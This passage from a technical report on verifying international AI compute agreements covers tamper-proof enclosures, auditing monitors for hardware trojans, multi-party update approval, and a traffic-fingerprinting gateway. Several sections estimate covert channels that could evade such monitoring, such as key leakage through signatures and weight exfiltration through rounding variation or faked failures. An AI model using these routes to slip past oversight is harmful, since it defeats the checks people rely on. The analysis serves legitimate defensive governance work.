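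False alarms would be expensive with any of these methods. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs needs about 1,400 NVL72 racks. If each rack's enclosure gave a false alarm once a century, the data centre would lose about 14 racks, or 1,000 GPUs, a year. A hostile government could also try to set off the alarms. A system that erases keys and waits for an inspector would be much cheaper to operate, but would not stop an owner who decided to break the rules openly.

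### Existing secure enclosures

Makers of cryptographic processors have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates their security from level 1 to level 4, the highest. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model.

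This is the best evidence that strong enclosures are possible, but the makers publish little about how their protections work. Petrie and Aarne think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. The University of Cambridge's TAMPER Laboratory, which studies hardware security, warns that manufacturers have often made unjustified claims about tamper resistance.

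Research on protecting circuit boards has a similar weakness. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor complain in *SoK* that recent papers propose many ways to detect changes to a board but rarely discuss implementation mistakes or how the detector fits into the system's overall security. These omissions matter because even a very sensitive mesh is of little use if an attacker can tamper with the circuit that reads it.

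Companies have started to develop enclosures specifically for AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites Happel's 2026 work at TamperSec as an example of a tamper-proof enclosure for accelerators. According to the company's recruitment post, its product is meant to prevent attackers from modifying chips, stealing weights or disabling governance mechanisms, and its engineers work on sensor layers and conductive traces. The post gives no test results, so it is evidence that TamperSec is building such an enclosure, but not that the enclosure works.

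Developers may pay for better enclosures to protect their own models. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper protection around an accelerator's processing cores and memory, to help make top-level security possible by 2028 or 2029. A flexHEG could use much of the same technology. However, a developer that buys an enclosure to keep thieves out will probably want to open it for repairs, while a monitor may have to keep the developer out too.

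### Cooling a sealed accelerator

A B200 GPU produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure cannot simply be a sealed box. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast connections between chips as the main obstacles, because both have to pass through the enclosure.

One option is to place a protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate. This keeps the enclosure small, but the layer has to be extremely thin and conduct heat well. At 1,200 watts, each additional 0.01°C per watt of thermal resistance makes the chip 12°C hotter. On a 16 cm² chip, a copper layer 0.1 mm thick would add only about 0.2°C, while the same thickness of ordinary plastic would add more than 300°C. A sensing mesh needs electrical insulation between its wires, and most cheap insulators conduct heat poorly.

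The other option is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure as well. An air-cooled enclosure needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape.

NVL72 racks use liquid cooling, which needs much smaller openings than air cooling to carry heat away. The 72 GPUs alone produce about 86 kilowatts. If water warmed by 10°C as it passed through the rack, about two litres a second would have to flow in and out. The pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to an outside loop at the wall.

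The closed loop leaves fewer openings but adds equipment that can fail. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) notes that cooling plates mounted directly on chips can leak and damage equipment, and proposes software to predict leaks from sensor readings. Early warning would be especially useful in a sealed rack, where a technician could not easily reach a loose fitting.

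### Repairs to a sealed rack

The 466 interruptions to Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run give a rough estimate of how often a sealed rack would have hardware faults. Spread evenly over 16,000 GPUs, they come to 2.1 per 72 GPUs. Petrie and Aarne quote Meta's finding that 78% of the unexpected interruptions had confirmed hardware causes, which means at most 1.6 hardware faults per 72 GPUs during the run, or about 11 a year.

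Many of these faults would not require anyone to open the rack, because some clear after a restart and others are in cables or switches outside it. The H100s in Meta's run were in smaller servers than the NVL72, so newer racks may be either more reliable or less.

Repairs are the main argument against large enclosures, but smaller ones have to fit the hardware more closely and cost more to design. Size also affects how much an attacker can afford to spend. The last column below divides the $1 billion budget by the number of enclosures around 100,000 GPUs:

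| Enclosure | GPUs inside | Hardware faults a year, at most | Attacker's budget per enclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single accelerator | 1 | 0.15 | $10,000 |
| Compute tray | 4 | 0.6 | $40,000 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 11 | $720,000 |
| Whole data centre | 100,000 | About 15,000 | $1 billion |

If one hardware fault in four required a new GPU, a sealed rack would lose nearly three GPUs a year, or 11 over four years. An operator could avoid opening the rack by including 11 spares, but this would add about 15% to the number of GPUs, three times the cost increase that Petrie and Aarne think a regulation could justify. If only one fault in ten required a replacement, the rack would still need four or five spares, or about 6% more GPUs.

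Spares are easier to use in an NVL72 than in a grid of Google's TPUs. Every GPU in an NVL72 connects through central switches, so the others can often continue if one fails. In a TPU grid, a failed chip can interrupt the routes between its neighbours.

The alternative is to open racks under supervision. At one replacement for every four faults, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have to open about ten racks a day. Inspectors would need to watch each repair and reseal the rack, because an owner could use maintenance as cover for tampering. Ten a day seems manageable for a permanent team of inspectors but not for one that visits a few times a year.

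### Securing the whole building

At the largest scale, the enclosure is the whole data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an agreement under which every accelerator would be in a monitored facility, with inspectors on site and tamper-proof cameras. The operator would have to turn off any hardware whose activity inspectors could not verify, and let them confirm that it stayed off. As a last resort, the operator could cut power to the entire site from a single point.

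This approach works with existing chips and avoids most of the cooling and repair problems. It would also protect an interlock in a network card, or a gateway that records the building's external network traffic. But inspectors would have to accept that staff and replacement parts constantly move through the building, and any of this movement could hide an attack on a few chips.

It offers little protection against a state that breaks the treaty openly, because the state could expel the inspectors and turn the power back on. Tamper-responsive enclosures inside the building would at least slow the state down. If a laboratory needed one day to open each rack without triggering its defences, 20 laboratories would need about ten weeks to free 100,000 GPUs, and the other parties to the treaty would have that long to respond.

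## Auditing the monitor itself

An enclosure also protects any flaw or back door in the monitor inside it. Before anyone seals it, both sides need good reasons to believe that the monitor will not leak the developer's weights, let a rival shut down the chips or sign false certificates for a cheat. Under a treaty, each state has all these worries, because it owns monitored chips and also relies on the monitors attached to other states' chips.

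Testing a finished monitor cannot rule these problems out. A back door might respond only to one secret 128-bit number, and a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need more than 10^21 years to find it. So auditors must also examine how the monitor works inside.

### What an auditor has to examine

How much there is to examine depends on where the monitor is:

| Monitor | What the auditor has to check | What would probably stay secret |
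| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware inside a GPU | The monitoring code, any other code that could override it, and the processor that runs it | Most of the firmware and the design of the chip |
| Separate open-source device on the data path | Its circuits, its firmware and its connection to the link | The chip factory's own components |
| Open-source block inside a network card or accelerator | The block, and every circuit around it that could bypass or mislead it | The rest of the chip |

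Even if Nvidia published its monitoring firmware, an auditor would still have to confirm that the GPU was running that code and nothing that interfered with it. The GPU could sign a statement confirming this, but the signature would come from the same closed chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that Nvidia's GPUs have no dedicated hardware security module (a processor reserved for security). They have the GPU System Processor, which does many other jobs, so the auditor could not limit the review to one small component.

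An interlock built as a separate device is much easier to audit, because the auditor can take one apart and study all of it. Its designers can also put security ahead of speed. But the fastest practical interlock is probably an open-source block inside a commercial network card, which would be harder to audit. Even if the block matched its published design, a few extra wires elsewhere on the card could feed it false data.

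A block inside an accelerator has the same problem on a larger scale, since an H100 contains about 80 billion transistors. Petrie's embedded off-switches are small and simple, but there would be thousands of them. Petrie proposes auditing the design and imaging a sample of chips to check that the blocks do not leak data or stop legitimate work. The auditor would have to check both the blocks and their connections.

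### Open-source starting points

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source roots of trust, the small circuits that a chip relies on to check its firmware and protect its identity keys. OpenTitan can be a separate chip, while Caliptra is a block that companies can build into data-centre processors. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, along with AMD, Google and Microsoft. seL4, the core of an operating system, has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have proved mathematically that the code follows its specification.

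Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that an internationally trusted monitor could use all three. They are more doubtful about commercial security modules. Companies design these to resist less determined attackers and rush to release them before competitors do, and customers often cannot judge how secure they are.

None of these projects monitors AI workloads. A root of trust could show which firmware a guarantee processor was running, but engineers would still have to add the circuits that read the traffic and the software that interprets it. The published designs also tend to leave out parts that the chip factory supplies, such as memory and analogue circuits.

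Readers of an open design may still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generated random numbers using published constants, and whoever chose those constants could have kept a secret that made the numbers predictable. Nobody could tell from the constants whether such a secret existed.

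Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states review the design together and require a justification for every choice. The most suspicious states might insist on designing the monitor jointly from the start. Aarne and Petrie think joint design is most likely to be necessary for the enclosure, because engineers cannot prove the strength of a physical barrier the way they can prove facts about code.

No such shared design exists yet. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expects to release its first hardware governance design profile in late 2026 and to support proof-of-concept systems later.

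### Comparing chips with the design

A sound design doesn't protect the monitor if the factory makes a different chip. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, which might leak a key, corrupt results or stop the chip from working. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, associates trojans mostly with the early stages of design and manufacturing.

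Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design. Technicians would strip a chip layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software would then compare the images with the layout the designer sent to the factory. Scanning destroys the chip, so auditors can scan only a sample.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made 40 small changes to the layout files of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the real chips. The other team found 37 and missed three, all in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features.

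Designers could build a separate guarantee processor on an older manufacturing process than accelerators and fast network cards use. Its larger features would be easier to check, but the processor would be slower and use more power. A block that shares a die with an accelerator or an 800 Gb/s network card must use the same newer process as the rest of the die.

Some trojans do not change the visible layout. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how altering only the impurities that determine how transistors behave could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design without causing it to fail its tests. Sugawara and colleagues later found that some imaging methods can reveal such changes, so an auditor would have to include one in the scan.

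Auditing is also difficult because engineers describe a chip's logic in code, which software then turns into a layout. An auditor has to confirm that the layout implements the published logic and that the factory followed the layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists matching a scanned chip to the original code as an unsolved problem. Publishing the final layout would help, but factories often treat the shapes of their standard components as trade secrets.

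Aarne and Petrie would test about one finished device in 1,000 especially thoroughly, with detailed imaging for some of them. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was in the sample. If imaging detected the change only half the time, the chance of catching the attacker would fall to 39%. If only one device had been altered, the chance of detection would be at most 0.1%.

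Sampling is much better at finding a change to the factory's mask, because that would put the same trojan in every chip. To avoid detection, an attacker has to alter a smaller batch and get it to the right data centre. Aarne and Petrie would make that harder by sending chips to randomly chosen testing facilities and then to randomly chosen customers. They would also lock factory equipment to the approved design, station observers from each major bloc on site, and pay security researchers who found weaknesses.

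All of this assumes that the auditors have the design and some influence over production. They would have neither for a GPU or network card already on sale. *COVERT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect trojans in off-the-shelf hardware, notes that most methods need either the design or a chip known to be clean.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys possible attacks from design to manufacturing and the available defences, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. The attacks include trojans hidden in components bought from other companies, changes to impurities, and swapping the die inside a chip's package. A software update cannot correct any of these once the chip is in use.

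Ilhan and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of defence, with the strictest checks on the most important chips. This approach suits a separate guarantee processor better than firmware, because inspectors could concentrate on one small component instead of verifying every accelerator. They also propose ways for manufacturers to share evidence without revealing trade secrets, and neutral organisations to carry out the checks. A chipmaker might accept a neutral organisation more readily than inspectors from a rival state.

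### FPGAs and processors that vote

Auditors could reduce the factory's influence by putting the monitor's logic on an FPGA, a regular grid of general-purpose circuits that the customer configures after manufacture. The regular structure should make an unexpected change easier to find in a scan, and an attacker at the factory cannot know where the customer will place the important logic. Petrie and Aarne add that the owner could use different but equivalent configurations on different devices, so that a trojan aimed at one layout would probably not work on the others.

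However, some parts of an FPGA have fixed positions, including its external connections, so an attacker could still target those parts. Auditors would also have to check the software that turns the published design into a configuration. It is still difficult to reach the 800 Gb/s that an interlock needs with an FPGA.

Petrie and Aarne's three guarantee processors from different manufacturers reduce the need to trust any one factory. The table compares majority voting with two other arrangements, assuming that each manufacturer makes one processor and cannot interfere with the others:

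| Arrangement | Manufacturers needed to approve a false result | Manufacturers needed to stop the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three that vote | 2 | 2 |

Three processors look better than two, but two rival blocs might not be able to agree on a neutral manufacturer for the third. If one bloc supplied two of the three, it could outvote the other. Aarne and Petrie instead describe two processors, one from each bloc, that lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could falsify a certificate alone, but either could stop the chips. The duplication might raise the total overhead from, say, 5% to 10%.

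Voting also requires both sides to trust the shared circuit that compares the processors' answers and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. The processors would all give the same wrong answer if they received false data from the same buffer or ran software with the same mistake.

### Approving updates

An interlock reduces the code that auditors have to trust, because they no longer have to rely on everything inside the GPU. But they still have to trust the guarantee processor's own firmware, which has to manage keys, count operations and check compute graphs. If the guarantee processor is part of a network card, auditors also have to make sure the card's firmware cannot alter the buffer first.

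Reviewers have to repeat some of this work after every update. They can read the new source code, compile it themselves and confirm that the result is identical to the file the device will install. This protects against a company that publishes safe code and ships something else, provided the device installs only the file the reviewers approved.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if enough named parties have approved it. A common method is a *k*-of-*n* rule, which requires signatures from at least *k* of *n* parties. Suppose five states each have a signing key, the device stores the five matching public keys, and the rule is 4-of-5. Each state checks the update and signs it if satisfied. The device counts the valid signatures and installs the update only if there are at least four. A thief would have to steal four keys to install a malicious version, whereas ordinary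 GPU firmware needs only the manufacturer's signature.

A higher threshold protects against unwanted updates but makes necessary ones easier to block:

| Rule | States that can approve an update together | States that can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, three allies could impose new limits on the other two. Under a 5-of-5 rule, one state could refuse a security patch, perhaps because its intelligence agency was exploiting the flaw.

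Petrie and Aarne suggest different approval requirements for different kinds of update. Security patches might need three of five signatures, for example, and new rules all five. But someone has to confirm that a patch does not also change the rules, and reviewers may disagree about whether a change is a repair or a new rule. Permanent limits on future rules, as in Dalrymple's original vision, would avoid some of these disputes, but nobody could correct the limits later.

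Compulsory updates would make a veto more powerful. If chips stopped after three months without new firmware, then under the 4-of-5 rule two states could shut down every monitored chip by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider letting the current version run longer when the parties disagree, and having a basic set of rules to fall back on. These measures would keep the chips running but might leave a known flaw unfixed.

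The conflict is milder if the monitor only verifies past use. A state could refuse an update without losing its chips, and the other parties could refuse certificates from the old version.

### The objection to any built-in control

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In August it published a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

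Reber argued that any built-in means of outside control, whatever its original purpose, would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping the means to decrypt them. Researchers found flaws in the system, and it was never widely used.

Supporters of monitoring reply that Clipper used a secret algorithm and gave one government special access, whereas a flexHEG would use a published design and could require several governments to approve its rules. They add that Petrie and colleagues' design would keep the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely, and that a monitor used only to sign certificates would not need a way to stop the chip.

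Another reply is that customers already have to trust Nvidia not to misuse the firmware on its GPUs' management processors. This weakens the claim that omitting a monitor avoids central control. But that existing risk does not justify adding another, and a monitor with a licence check would give regulators a power over running chips that they do not have now.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* partly accepts the objection. It recommends caution with any verification system that can also enforce rules, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. Reber's argument therefore counts most against a compulsory off-switch in a closed chip, and less against a separate open-source device that can only report.

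The H20 dispute also shows how hard it would be for American firmware to win trust in China. The regulator raised concerns about a back door without publishing technical evidence of one, and Nvidia's denials could not settle the matter.

Even a monitor that only reports could leak secrets through its signatures. A signature often includes a random number, and a malicious monitor could replace it with one that encodes part of a secret. At 8 bits per certificate, it could leak a 256-bit key in 32 certificates, all of which would look normal to the owner.

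### A gateway that neither side has to trust

One way to avoid auditing a closed chip is to use the separate network taps that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes. They could work with existing chips, although the strongest versions would need changes to the hardware beside the accelerator. Both sides would have to vet the taps, and the processors inside them would still need most of the checks described above.

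Naci Cankaya and colleagues try to remove that requirement in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their gateway would handle all the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Each side would supply some of the gateway's parts and check the other's.

Suppose the data centre sends an answer to a customer. The gateway handles each packet of the answer as follows:

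1. It overwrites parts of the packet's header that the developer could use to hide a message. Where the header needs random numbers, it uses ones that the developer and verifier have generated together.
2. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so the developer cannot send a message through small differences in timing.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the packet's contents, usually together with those of other packets, and sends only the hash to the verifier.
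4. An optical splitter on that link gives the developer an exact copy of the signal. The developer computes the same hash and confirms that nothing else has left.

The first step matters because even a harmless-looking choice can carry information. A sender that can choose between two port numbers for each connection and makes 1,000 connections a second can send about 10 MB of hidden data a day.

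To generate a shared random number, each side first commits to its own number, so it cannot change that number after learning the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them with XOR. If the developer chose 1011 and the verifier chose 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chose at random. The two sides prepare these numbers in advance, so packets do not have to wait for them.

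The splitter, which contains no code, divides the light in a fibre into two copies, and optical isolators stop anyone from sending a signal back. The verifier's processor can read the developer's unencrypted traffic, but its only outgoing link carries the hashes, which the developer checks. A component the developer controls evens out the timing of the hashes, and the verifier uses another splitter to confirm that this component has not altered them.

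The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching inputs, outputs and settings to a secure facility that reruns the work. If the new output has the same hash, the developer's account of that traffic is probably true. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who had misreported one record in 1,000.

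The verifier could try to recover hashed text by guessing it. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a hash of a single token would have about 200,000 possible inputs. Cankaya and colleagues recommend including at least ten tokens in each hash, or hashing many packets together.

Storage seems affordable. For 100,000 Hopper GPUs answering requests at full speed, the developer would have to keep up to 1,260 petabytes a year. At early-2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

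This system could catch a developer who secretly answered customers with an undeclared model, because the declared one would not reproduce the same answers. It would also make it hard to send a finished model out openly. Several hidden routes would remain:

| Hidden route | Estimated capacity at worst | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small variations in the AI's answers | 40 Mbit/s from 200,000 GPUs | Make the calculations exactly repeatable, or add noise that hides the variations |
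| Faked hardware failures | About 1,200 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates, or add random interruptions |
| Number and order of packets | Potentially very high | Fix the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections, which leaves only the signals sent by opening and closing connections |

The first route exists because the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences when it reruns the work. At 40 Mbit/s, a developer could send out a 1 TB model in less than three days, or 100 MB of model changes in 20 seconds. These figures assume every GPU is answering requests at full speed and the developer controls every answer. Repeating the work exactly would close most of the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's release of suitable software for a large commercial model.

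The gateway cannot detect work whose results stay inside. A developer could use spare GPUs to train a forbidden model, ask it a question and send out a short answer. Even faked failures could carry about 150 characters a day. To rule out such hidden work, the verifier would also need power readings or some other measure of how busy the GPUs were. The gateway does not limit hidden messages coming in, and its security depends on inspectors finding every other route out of the building, including radio signals and signals sent over power lines.

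Rerunning the work also moves some of the trust problem to the facility that does it. The verifier needs correct results from that facility, and the developer needs it to keep the data secret. Cankaya and colleagues suggest controlling the facility's connections with similar taps. They focus on checking responses to customers' requests. Checking weights that left the data centre after months of training could take far more computation than rerunning a few conversations.

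Nobody has published a test of the complete gateway. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 Gbit/s. However, other researchers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

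They also plan to describe taps for the network inside the data centre, which could capture the data that accelerators exchange. These taps would have far more to record. The estimated outgoing traffic through the gateway is about 40 GB/s in total for 100,000 GPUs, while a single 800 Gb/s network card can send 100 GB/s.
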